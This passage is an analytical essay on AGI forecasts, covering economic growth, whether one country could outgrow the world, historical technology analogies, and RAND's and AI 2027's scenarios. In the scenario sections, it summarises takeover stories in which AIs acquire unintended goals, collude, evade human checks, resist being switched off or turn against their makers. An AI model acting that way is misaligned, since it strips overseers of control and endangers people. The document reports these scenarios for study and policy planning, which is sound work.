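Energy is a more distant limit. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman estimates that people use about 10 trillion watts, while sunlight delivers about 200,000 trillion. Capturing 5 per cent of that sunlight would supply about a thousand times present energy use, or more than a million watts per person. Each person's share could run 50,000 AI workers as efficient as the human brain, or 10,000 robots that use as much power as a human body. Energy use would reach this level in about 26 years if it grew in line with output at 30 per cent a year. Shulman thinks the hardest limit on Earth is waste heat, which would eventually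 force industry to move into space.

Regulation could slow growth much sooner. Housing in New York and San Francisco sells for several times what it costs to build, largely because of legal limits on construction. Shulman doubts that such rules would stop explosive growth, and points out that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly. But if some governments allowed rapid construction and others forbade it, growth would be very unequal between countries.

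In 2025, Trammell and Korinek found that economic growth was not rising, that computing equipment's share of capital was not growing quickly, and that language models had raised productivity only modestly. But they add that explosive growth might come with very little warning if AI automates research first.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that a country produces 25 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while all the others grow by 3 per cent. If world output starts at 100, after five years the country's output is about 93 and the other countries' combined output is about 87, so its share is about 52 per cent. After ten years the figures are about 345 and 101, and its share is about 77 per cent.

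The result depends on the others failing to catch up. If they adopted the same technology after two years and then also grew by 30 per cent a year, the leader's share would rise to about 35 per cent and stay there. With steady growth, a head start increases a country's share only until the others match its growth rate.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a different pattern, in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one with the same technology. Suppose two isolated countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. By the time the first country's output approaches infinity, the second's has only tripled. Real growth would hit some limit before then, but by that point the first country might already produce nearly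 all of the two countries' combined output.

Trade weakens this argument. A country with 25 per cent of world output couldn't pull ahead this way if the others traded with each other, because together they would form the larger economy. It would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share if it leads in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

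No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might reduce a country's output to a third for a while. A country that expected its economy to double every year might accept that, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms. Davidson also asks whether a bloc of countries would be afraid to break away from the rest, since 51 per cent of the world could leave the other 49 behind and then split again. A shared ideology might prevent a second split, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

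Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the world. If the United States had the best AI and Germany had factories and skilled workers, American AI companies would compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, who would build the robots in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but that would cost its companies a lot of money and might hand the business to Chinese rivals. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology. In the most likely version, a group of democracies would extend today's controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind.

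A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because no human employees would know them and there would be no room for human spies. That might protect research methods, but it would do less to protect products, since a rival can take a robot apart or train its own AI on the answers of one it has paid to use.

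Even a single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would have to build more machinery than the rest of the world owns, about $400 trillion worth, before its rivals caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery and doubled that every month, this would take nine months. Davidson estimates that the doubling time soon after AGI would be about a year, although a burst of very fast AI progress beforehand could shorten it.

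### How long a lead lasts

So far, AI companies have found it hard to keep new methods to themselves. Davidson's essay gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on the training techniques of American companies. Even an announcement can help competitors. When OpenAI presented its o1 model, it published a graph of performance against the computing power the model used to answer, which made similar systems much easier for others to build.

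A short lead matters little if growth is steady. In the arithmetic above, a three-month head start would raise the leader's share of world output only from 25 per cent to about 26. The same head start would matter far more if AI greatly sped up research. Running AI also takes chips, so a country with an equally good model but fewer chips could get much less work out of it.

Davidson sees the United States' existing export controls on AI chips as an early step towards a bloc that tries to outgrow its authoritarian rivals. But the controls can't block everything that would help China. For example, Davidson expects China's developing chip industry to benefit from innovations by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

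In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026), an economist at the research organisation RAND, models when a lead in AI would grow and when it would fade. The model has a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates data for improving the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and slow investment counteract these effects. The two economies converged in about 20 per cent of 4,000 simulated cases, and in about half the leader became at least a hundred times richer within 20 years.

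These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the strength of each effect at random from a range, and five-eighths of the values in the range for AI quality make a lead grow by itself. Such cases accounted for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The other 4 per cent are more informative, because they show that a lead could become overwhelming through investment and learning even if AI did not improve itself.

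Sytsma also tested the effect of the follower restricting the leader's chips, learning and construction once the leader was five times richer. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only about 12 per cent of cases with it. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would probably struggle to impose such restrictions, which is a further reason for a follower to act early.

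### From wealth to power

Shulman expects economic growth to increase military strength, because the same robots and AI workers that build factories can build weapons. A country that stayed out of the race might face rivals with economies ten, a hundred and eventually a thousand times as large. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, including drone swarms, effective missile defences and hacking that could cripple an enemy's forces. On this view, a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be decisive even before the leader was much richer.

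Nuclear weapons are the hardest problem for this argument. A country with a hundred times its rival's output still can't risk losing its largest cities, so it would need to stop or destroy nearly all the rival's missiles. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mostly give destructive power to more people. Much richer countries have also lost wars to opponents who cared more about the outcome.

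Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that having AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. Its government and companies would have to use it for particular valuable tasks, and it would have to be cheaper or better than the alternatives. The report identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

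1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the information that people around the world receive
3. new military capabilities
4. misaligned AI on a large scale, or loss of control over it
5. political effects that follow from the other changes

The first three mechanisms would mostly help the country that used AGI best, which need not be the country that built it first. Loss of control could hurt the leader most, since it would have handed more of its economy and army to AI. Political effects could also hurt the leader most, since a country whose output grew 20 per cent a year while most of its voters lost their jobs might become too divided to use its new strength abroad. The mechanisms could also work against each other, for example if a government slowed the spread of AI at home to keep order and lost some of the growth.

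According to Stokes, AGI is becoming a higher priority in China but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. That approach may be sensible if useful applications matter more than the most advanced model. The report also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Any country in second place could follow the same advice, which supports Davidson's doubts about keeping the technology secret.

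### One power or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says a country has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country that used such a lead fully could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. That body could be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI, as long as it could prevent challenges to its position. A singleton need not be cruel or undemocratic, and countries could also create one by agreeing to set up an institution strong enough to overrule them all.

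The opposite extreme is a world of many powers of comparable strength, none able to impose its will on the others. Hanson's economy of competing cities and clans is an example. Many mixtures of the two extremes are possible, and RAND alone has sketched eight futures for AGI and world politics.

A singleton could end arms races and enforce limits on dangerous technology, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes or shelter people who fled from it. With many powers, people could leave a badly governed country, and one country's terrible error would not necessarily ruin the others. But each country would be under pressure to automate its economy and army as fast as its rivals.

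Davidson's essay deliberately leaves out how other countries would respond to one power pulling ahead. In the arithmetic above, they would see its share of world output rise from 25 to 52 per cent in five years, and at the start most of the world's soldiers and weapons would be outside its control. They could form a rival trading bloc, sabotage its data centres or threaten war. A lead that grew slowly enough for everyone to see would be much harder to turn into a singleton than one that became decisive within a few months, before rival governments understood what was happening.

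## Lessons drawn from earlier technological revolutions

How much warning rival governments would get depends partly on how quickly companies, armies and ministries can put a new technology to use. Steam, electricity and computers provide some evidence of that speed. People who apply this evidence to AI usually rely on reference-class forecasting, which means picking past events of the same kind and expecting a similar course. For example, someone planning a new kitchen could ask ten neighbours how long theirs took instead of adding up the time each job ought to take. The neighbours' average is usually more accurate because it includes delays that nobody plans for.

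The lessons depend on which past events are comparable to AI. If AI belongs with steam, electricity and computing, its economic gains may take decades to appear. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam did little for British growth until after 1830, according to research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that the IMF (2025) described in its magazine. Electric motors took nearly 40 years to produce large gains in American factories. Computing took about 25, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in US productivity growth in the mid-1990s.

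These delays average about 40 years, which, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, puts the payoff from AI in the early 2060s. But each delay was at least a third shorter than the one before, and if that continued, the payoff would come in the late 2030s. Robin Hanson instead uses past changes in the growth rate of the whole world economy, and gets an economy that doubles every few weeks.

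### Factories that had to be rebuilt

Electrification is the standard example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, although engineers already foresaw how electricity would transform the factories (David 1990). The motors' share took about two more decades to reach half.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the steam-powered factory system that had to change. One engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. At first, owners electrified by replacing only the engine with a large motor. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut,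 drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

The large gains came when each machine had its own electric motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and shut down one section without stopping the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

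Slow learning only partly explains the delay. Scrapping a factory that still worked was seldom profitable. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when companies built large power stations and regional networks, helped by political changes that largely freed them from town regulators. Labour also became more expensive. Before the First World War, more than a million Europeans had been immigrating each year. After the war and new laws stopped this, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher in real terms than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, kept workers longer and had more reason to reorganise. If power had stayed expensive or labour cheap, the boom might have come much later, so forecasters cannot assume that the same 40-year delay will apply to AI.

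### Railways and the salaried manager

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railways and the telegraph created the modern corporation. Railways had to prevent collisions on single tracks that were too long for one owner to supervise. After a fatal head-on crash in Massachusetts in 1841, the Western Railroad split its line into three divisions, with managers who reported to a headquarters. The telegraph later let headquarters follow the trains from hour to hour. Chandler found no middle managers in the United States as late as 1840. By 1891 the Pennsylvania Railroad employed more than 110,000 people, nearly three times as many as the US armed forces.

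Railways also gave manufacturers fast, reliable transport to a national market. Firms that made cigarettes, canned meat or sewing machines could produce at high volume, and many took over their own purchasing and distribution because existing merchants couldn't handle that volume. In Coase's terms, doing the work in-house had become cheaper than buying it.

The same technologies also made markets easier to use, and the economist Richard Langlois argued in 2003 that Chandler's giant corporation was a temporary solution for a period when few outside suppliers could meet a mass producer's needs. As markets grew in the late twentieth century, firms went back to buying more from specialists. In this account, large firms came first and specialised markets caught up decades later. Imas and colleagues expect the reverse order for AI, with firms shrinking before some of them become enormous. The railway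 case therefore doesn't settle whether AI would make firms larger or smaller. It is better evidence that new coordination technology changes who manages whom, and that new companies often make the change first.

### Votes and taxes in industrial states

States grew and suffrage widened after industrialisation, but slowly. The economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht estimated that government spending in today's rich countries averaged about 11 per cent of national income around 1870, 13 per cent in 1913, 28 per cent in 1960 and more than 40 per cent by 1980. In Britain, reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to about 60 per cent of men. Women got the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, more than 150 years after the first water-powered cotton mills.

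Historians and economists disagree about why the vote spread as countries industrialised. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in 2000 that elites feared revolution by factory workers, who could organise because they were crowded into cities. In their account, elites offered the vote because it was a more believable concession than a one-off payment. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico replied in 2004 that many in Britain's elite wanted reform, because politicians with a larger electorate would spend on sewers and clean water instead of favours for a few. Others point to parties looking for new supporters or, like Tilly, to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Industry was not strictly necessary, since France gave nearly all men the vote in 1848, when it was still mainly a country of farmers.

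These explanations have different implications for AI. If elites extended the vote because they feared revolt, AI police that could prevent any revolt would remove what protects it. If elites extended it because they wanted better public services, it might survive the loss of workers' bargaining power. All the explanations concern how people gained the vote, and keeping it may depend on different things. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted new registration rules. The state's landowners depended on Black workers throughout, so being economically necessary did not protect those workers' votes.

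### The case for decades

The best-known forecast that draws on this kind of history is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI to have as large an effect as electricity did, but over decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect society through the same steps as earlier powerful technologies, and because they think people can stay in control of it.

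*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's effects can be gradual even if AI progress does not slow down, because AI has effects only when people use it. A laboratory improves a model, someone turns it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations change their structures, contracts and rules. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mostly helps with the earliest. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay. Earlier software has also made many of the easy improvements, so the work that AI speeds up is often not what holds an organisation back.

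In *What will be left for us to work on*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) added evidence from software engineering, where AI has spread unusually fast. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what gets released. If writing and debugging became instant and nothing else changed, a team could produce at most one and a half times as much.

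The talk also distinguishes reliability from accuracy. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks can take over those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's group found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years of new models, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

In Narayanan's view, today's AI may already be capable enough to transform the economy, but reorganising work around it will take a couple of decades. That reorganisation has hardly begun, even in software. Narayanan denies that AI able to improve itself would automatically become superintelligent or put everyone out of work, because some limits lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. But Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity,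 and the 2025 guide concedes that self-improving AI would make the framework more likely to be wrong.

The weak point in Narayanan's argument for speed limits on AI adoption is its assumption that existing organisations have to do the adapting. Much of the gain from electricity came from new plants, and the railways were new companies. A fully automated firm could start without old departments to reorganise or staff to retrain, and if it worked well, its owners could copy it. The speed limits would then apply mainly to laws, customers and suppliers.

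Incumbents can use the law to hold back firms that use a new technology. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 2 miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag, and Parliament did not lift these limits until 1896. But governments have not always protected old trades. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who smashed textile machines between 1811 and 1816. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers stopped siding with threatened craftsmen once they feared falling behind rival states more than they feared unrest. By that reasoning, resistance to AI should last longest in licensed local services such as medicine and law, and be weakest in weapons and export industries.

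Narayanan thinks a company in which AI hires and fires people would be "already dystopian", even if the AI were aligned, and that policymakers should prevent it. Part of the forecast is therefore a hope about politics, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

### When growth itself changed speed

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson finds long periods of roughly steady growth in two million years of estimated world output, with a jump to a much faster rate between them. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years once farming took over. Hanson's preferred equation gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. Farming therefore grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. After another jump of similar size, output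 would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

On this view, electricity and computers are changes within the industrial period, so their slow adoption is weak evidence about the next jump. But the forecast rests on only two earlier jumps between economies and is sensitive to the equation used. Another equation in the paper fits the data nearly as well and allows the next doubling time to be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The 6.3-year doubling time is an estimate of where industrial growth is heading, since the economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the past half-century has been well below the long-run trend.

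The ancient figures are also poor. One growth modeller, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that sophisticated mathematics adds much insight when the data are so bad. Extrapolating such curves has gone wrong before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth had begun to slow by the early 1970s.

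Hanson is more cautious about dates than about speeds. The paper's methods give dates for the next jump that range from 1963, which had long passed when Hanson wrote, to 2162. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects the economy to switch to doubling every month or faster within a century or so, with the switch itself taking no more than five years.

Growth has sped up enormously twice, and neither change would have been visible in the growth figures of the period before it, because a new way of growing starts as a tiny part of the economy. In Hanson's illustration, it raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its usual value in one year and 6 per cent in the next, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in all of earlier history. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November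 that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That may well be true, but normal adoption now would also fit Hanson's model.

Each jump also brought new institutions. Farming made kingdoms and tax collectors possible, and industry brought the managerial corporation and the mass political party. Hanson's cases are a reason to expect new kinds of organisation after another jump, but these may be hard to predict from existing ones, as foragers could hardly have predicted tax collectors from the way their own bands worked.

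### When people are no longer scarce

In all these cases, machines took over some tasks but left others that only people could do. Advanced AI might leave no such tasks. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AI. If it will, past recoveries in employment are no guide, because displaced workers would have no other work to move into.

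Narayanan's reassuring examples all depend on some work remaining for people. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more branches and for a time employed more tellers. But the number of tellers has fallen by more than a third since the late 2000s, as customers moved to banking on their phones. Railways similarly increased the demand for horses, because horses carried goods to and from the station. Once cars, lorries and tractors could do nearly everything a horse did, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

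Comparing workers to horses is useful for thinking about wages but a poor guide to politics, because people own shares, vote and command armies, and horses never did. No earlier revolution shows how long people would keep these advantages if their work lost its value.

The nearest evidence for how AI might affect people's freedom by making labour less valuable comes from the Black Death, which made labour very scarce. It killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. In England wages rose, despite laws to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcomes differed because peasants in some places were better able to organise against their lords. If he is right, even a large change in the value of labour did not determine whether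 peasants became freer.

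## Scenarios and crisis exercises

Unlike historical comparisons, scenarios can include developments without precedent, such as workers that anyone can copy or machines that people might be unable to switch off. Scenario writers choose a future that seems possible, write down what would have to be true for it to come about, and follow the consequences. In crisis exercises, researchers tell officials and experts that part of such a future has just arrived and record what they decide. Neither method produces a probability, though readers often feel they have learned one.

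### How RAND built eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight ways AGI could change the balance of power between countries. They work at RAND and wrote for American policymakers, so they define each outcome mainly by what happens to the United States.

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a method RAND published in 1993. A planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, works out which of them could fail, and chooses signposts that would give early warning. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding assume dry weather, so they watch the forecast. Pavel and colleagues applied the method to imagined futures, and after each story they list the assumptions it depends on.

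They began by reviewing research on AI and geopolitics. The academic literature was thin, so they added statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios, favouring those with the largest effects over those that seemed most probable. They interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts, for about an hour each, showing them the drafts and asking which looked most likely, which they would prefer, and what was missing. The interviews changed the set a good deal, and only one draft title, "The Corked Bottle", was kept.

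The final set varies along two axes. The first is whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. Interviewees raised this repeatedly, and governments can influence it, for example by controlling chip exports. The second is who gains power. Interviewees disliked a simple choice between the United States "winning" and "losing", so Pavel and colleagues used four outcomes, giving eight combinations.

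| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and keep chips from their rivals | **The New '90s:** the US government and American companies build AGI together, more than a year ahead of everyone else |
| Its adversaries gain | **Cold War 2:** China reaches rough parity, and both sides arm themselves with autonomous weapons | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI helps China monitor and manage its society, while job losses and disinformation weaken the United States |
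| Both lose power | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and political radicals all get it | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape human control and become the dominant power |
| Development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** after a serious accident, countries sign a treaty that the United States and China quietly break | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears falling behind for good and takes military risks to prevent it |

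Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the axes affect each other. For example, if AGI were cheap to build, no country could easily dominate it, whatever its government wanted. They also considered an outcome in which the United States and China both gain while everyone else loses, but included it in the first two rows. A European or Indian author would probably have given it a separate row.

None of this shows how likely each future is. In six of the eight, the United States fares badly or AGI development stops altogether, but that reflects a decision to look for extreme outcomes. Pavel and colleagues asked their interviewees which drafts were most likely, but published the themes of the answers without a tally.

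### The New '90s and the AGI Coup

"The New '90s" begins with AI that helps attackers more than defenders, for example by finding software flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Wide access looks dangerous, so the US government takes direct control of the technology's development. Companies and the government build huge data centres. Export controls keep China short of computing power, and strict security stops anyone from stealing the models. Other countries get AGI more than a year after the US and put it to use years after the US does. American research in materials, biology and manufacturing speeds up, and the economy and armed forces grow stronger. Washington decides who else may use the technology.

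The scenario depends on many assumptions. The United States has to manage without much help from other countries, alignment has to work, and AGI must not undermine the government's legitimacy at home. Pavel and colleagues admit that the historical analogies are weaker here. The United States dominated the 1990s largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed, whereas in this scenario China falls further behind but remains intact and has nuclear weapons. A head start brings only a limited gain when growth is steady, so the scenario also requires either accelerating progress or a lead that quickly turns into military power.

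"Mushroom Cloud Computing" starts from much the same position, with an American lead and a China cut off from advanced chips, but China's leaders react differently. In the other scenario they accept falling behind. Here they reason as Japan's government did before Pearl Harbor, when sanctions convinced it that war was better than slow decline. Only by comparing the two scenarios can a reader see that the policy meant to secure the good outcome could also cause the war.

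"The New '90s" also treats the United States as one actor. It leaves a government in direct control of the world's most powerful technology and assumes that policymakers find ways to govern it properly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about almost exactly this situation in their work on coups, because a president or a few company executives could turn such control against everyone else. A country could "gain" in RAND's table while most of its citizens lost their say in how it was run.

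In "The AGI Coup", a few companies race to automate valuable work, including AI research, and build clearly superhuman systems. Armies increasingly depend on these systems for critical tasks, and anyone who is cautious falls behind. Because the companies use hurried methods, the AIs end up with aims of their own. The AIs coordinate, gain influence, and become so essential that people cannot turn them off even after noticing them misbehave. Governments still exist, but AIs determine much of what they do.

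Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions here, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Capable AI can acquire goals that its makers did not intend. Researchers have seen this in experiments.
2. Human checks fail to catch it. People do tend to defer to automated systems, especially when they have to decide quickly, and companies plan to use AI to supervise more advanced AI, which could compound mistakes.
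3. The AIs collude. Early research suggests that language models can, but on nothing like this scale.
4. Together they can overpower governments. Pavel and colleagues find this hard to assess and do not try to describe how it would happen.

If each of the four conditions had an even chance given the ones before it, all four would hold about one time in sixteen. But the scenario may not need all four, because AIs with bad aims would not need a coup if people handed over authority voluntarily. Pavel and colleagues mention that people might do this because AI runs things more efficiently, which is close to what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

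### Speed and concentration

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is written mainly for European policymakers. Its five scenarios vary by whether AI research becomes automated and speeds up or instead levels off, and by whether one actor dominates or several compete. They range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings.

In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data and investors lose patience. The outcome depends on one company's last enormous training run. If it disappoints, AI shares crash, but cheap, modest AI spreads into daily life and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research group breaks the model's safeguards by December 2027, and hackers use the unrestricted versions in ransomware attacks that overwhelm small firms and town governments.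 Governments then hurriedly ban the open publication of large models. No government decides whether the training run succeeds, but policymakers make the damage in the second ending worse by dismissing the breakthrough as a one-off.

"Big AI" deals more directly with who would hold power. In this scenario, AI agents become very capable but still need human supervision, and a few American firms control them. In one ending, AI brings growth but leaves workers behind. In the other, called "silicon blackmail", the firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. RAND's scenarios have no equivalent because their main actors are countries.

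Parts of "Plateau" can now be checked against events. In the scenario, progress levelled off by late 2026, but METR found that the length of software tasks AI can finish was doubling every few months. Talk of an AI arms race also largely faded in the scenario, yet RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), an interview from September, opens by observing that Washington and Silicon Valley increasingly see AGI as a race. The scenario was more accurate about use, since coding agents did become routine for software teams and other businesses have taken much longer to reorganise around AI. Signposts are meant to allow such checks, and the points where "Plateau" failed are informative even to readers who never believed it.

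### One detailed story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single story rather than a set of scenarios. The story often moves month by month and includes figures for computing power, numbers of AI workers and the speed of research. The writers drafted it one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly come next, and drew on about 25 role-playing exercises.

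AI 2027 describes a future in which an American company called OpenBrain leads AI development. Its agents are unreliable in 2025 and become useful programmers in 2026. Early in 2027 China steals one of its best models, and soon afterwards OpenBrain has AI that programs better than any person. By September its AI also does research better than any person. In October a leaked memo reveals that this AI may be working against its makers, and a committee of ten officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other the committee slows down and OpenBrain builds a system that people can check, which leaves the small group that controls the system with extraordinary power.

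By December 2026 some of the early part looked accurate. In the story, AI roughly doubles the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms by the end of 2026. In October, METR estimated that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast, with most of the gain due to AI. That is close to the story's figure, though it measures something a little different. Other parts have not happened. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) points out that several companies, not one, were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and tells a new story in which that continues through 2027. In *AI 2027* the Chinese government pulls its companies' research into one national project in mid-2026, but Chinese developers were still releasing rival models late in the year.

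The plot depends heavily on how many companies are in the lead. A committee that controls the only leading company can pause to check its AI with a delay of a few months. If three companies are level, the first to pause falls behind, so pausing requires an agreement among competitors or a government that can impose one.

The dates have moved back and forth. A note added to *AI 2027* in late 2025 explained that its writers had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that each writer's median, the date with even odds on either side, was somewhat later. They then moved their estimates later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, moved its estimates earlier again in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.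 Before the update, none of them gave better than even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research.

The update makes the timing of *AI 2027* look better than it did a year ago, but it is little evidence about the scenario's politics. The theft, the memo and the committee's vote are all still in the future, and AI could arrive when the scenario forecasts without any of them happening.

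### Why detail persuades

People naturally judge a story by how well it hangs together, not by counting the ways it could fail, and a good detail often makes it more coherent by supplying a cause. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect in 1982 on participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes it. But the typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the version with the invasion, which gave people a reason for the break.

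Merely imagining something can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to picture either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, they thought the candidate they had pictured was more likely to win.

Both effects could apply to *AI 2027*. The claim "AI will automate AI research in 2027" must be at least as probable as the same claim combined with China stealing a model and a divided oversight committee. Many readers find the shorter claim less probable, because it doesn't explain how this could happen. One remedy is to put a number on each important claim separately, as the AI Futures Project has done for its dates.

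Reading several scenarios helps too, because seeing eight possible endings makes it harder to be sure of one. But readers may assume that a set of scenarios covers nearly everything, or that its entries are equally likely. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the diagram left out major causes, people gave far too little extra weight to "all other problems", and experienced mechanics did the same. Readers of RAND's table could easily make this mistake with futures it omits, such as a takeover by a small group inside the leading country.

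### How the crisis exercises work

In a written scenario, the author chooses the decisions that seem plausible, whereas in an exercise other people make them. RAND has run a large series of exercises called "Day After AGI", adapted from a format it developed for nuclear crises in the 1990s. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that AGI's effects could be huge but are so uncertain that the US government probably won't legislate for them in advance. They think policy will more likely develop through a series of emergencies, so it makes sense to rehearse some.

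Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what it means and what to recommend. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players review their first decisions. Note-takers record what the players argued about, what they wished the government could do, and which plans they wanted to have ready. RAND then compares the notes from different runs of the same crisis.

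Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine crises, with more than 1,400 hours of play, and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". According to the page for RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of runs is now in the hundreds. These runs sample how certain people react to a story, but repeating them gives no evidence about how likely the story is to come true.

### Two Moonshots and the first-mover question

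*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis exercise called "Two Moonshots". In the first turn, US intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for direct government support, saying it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

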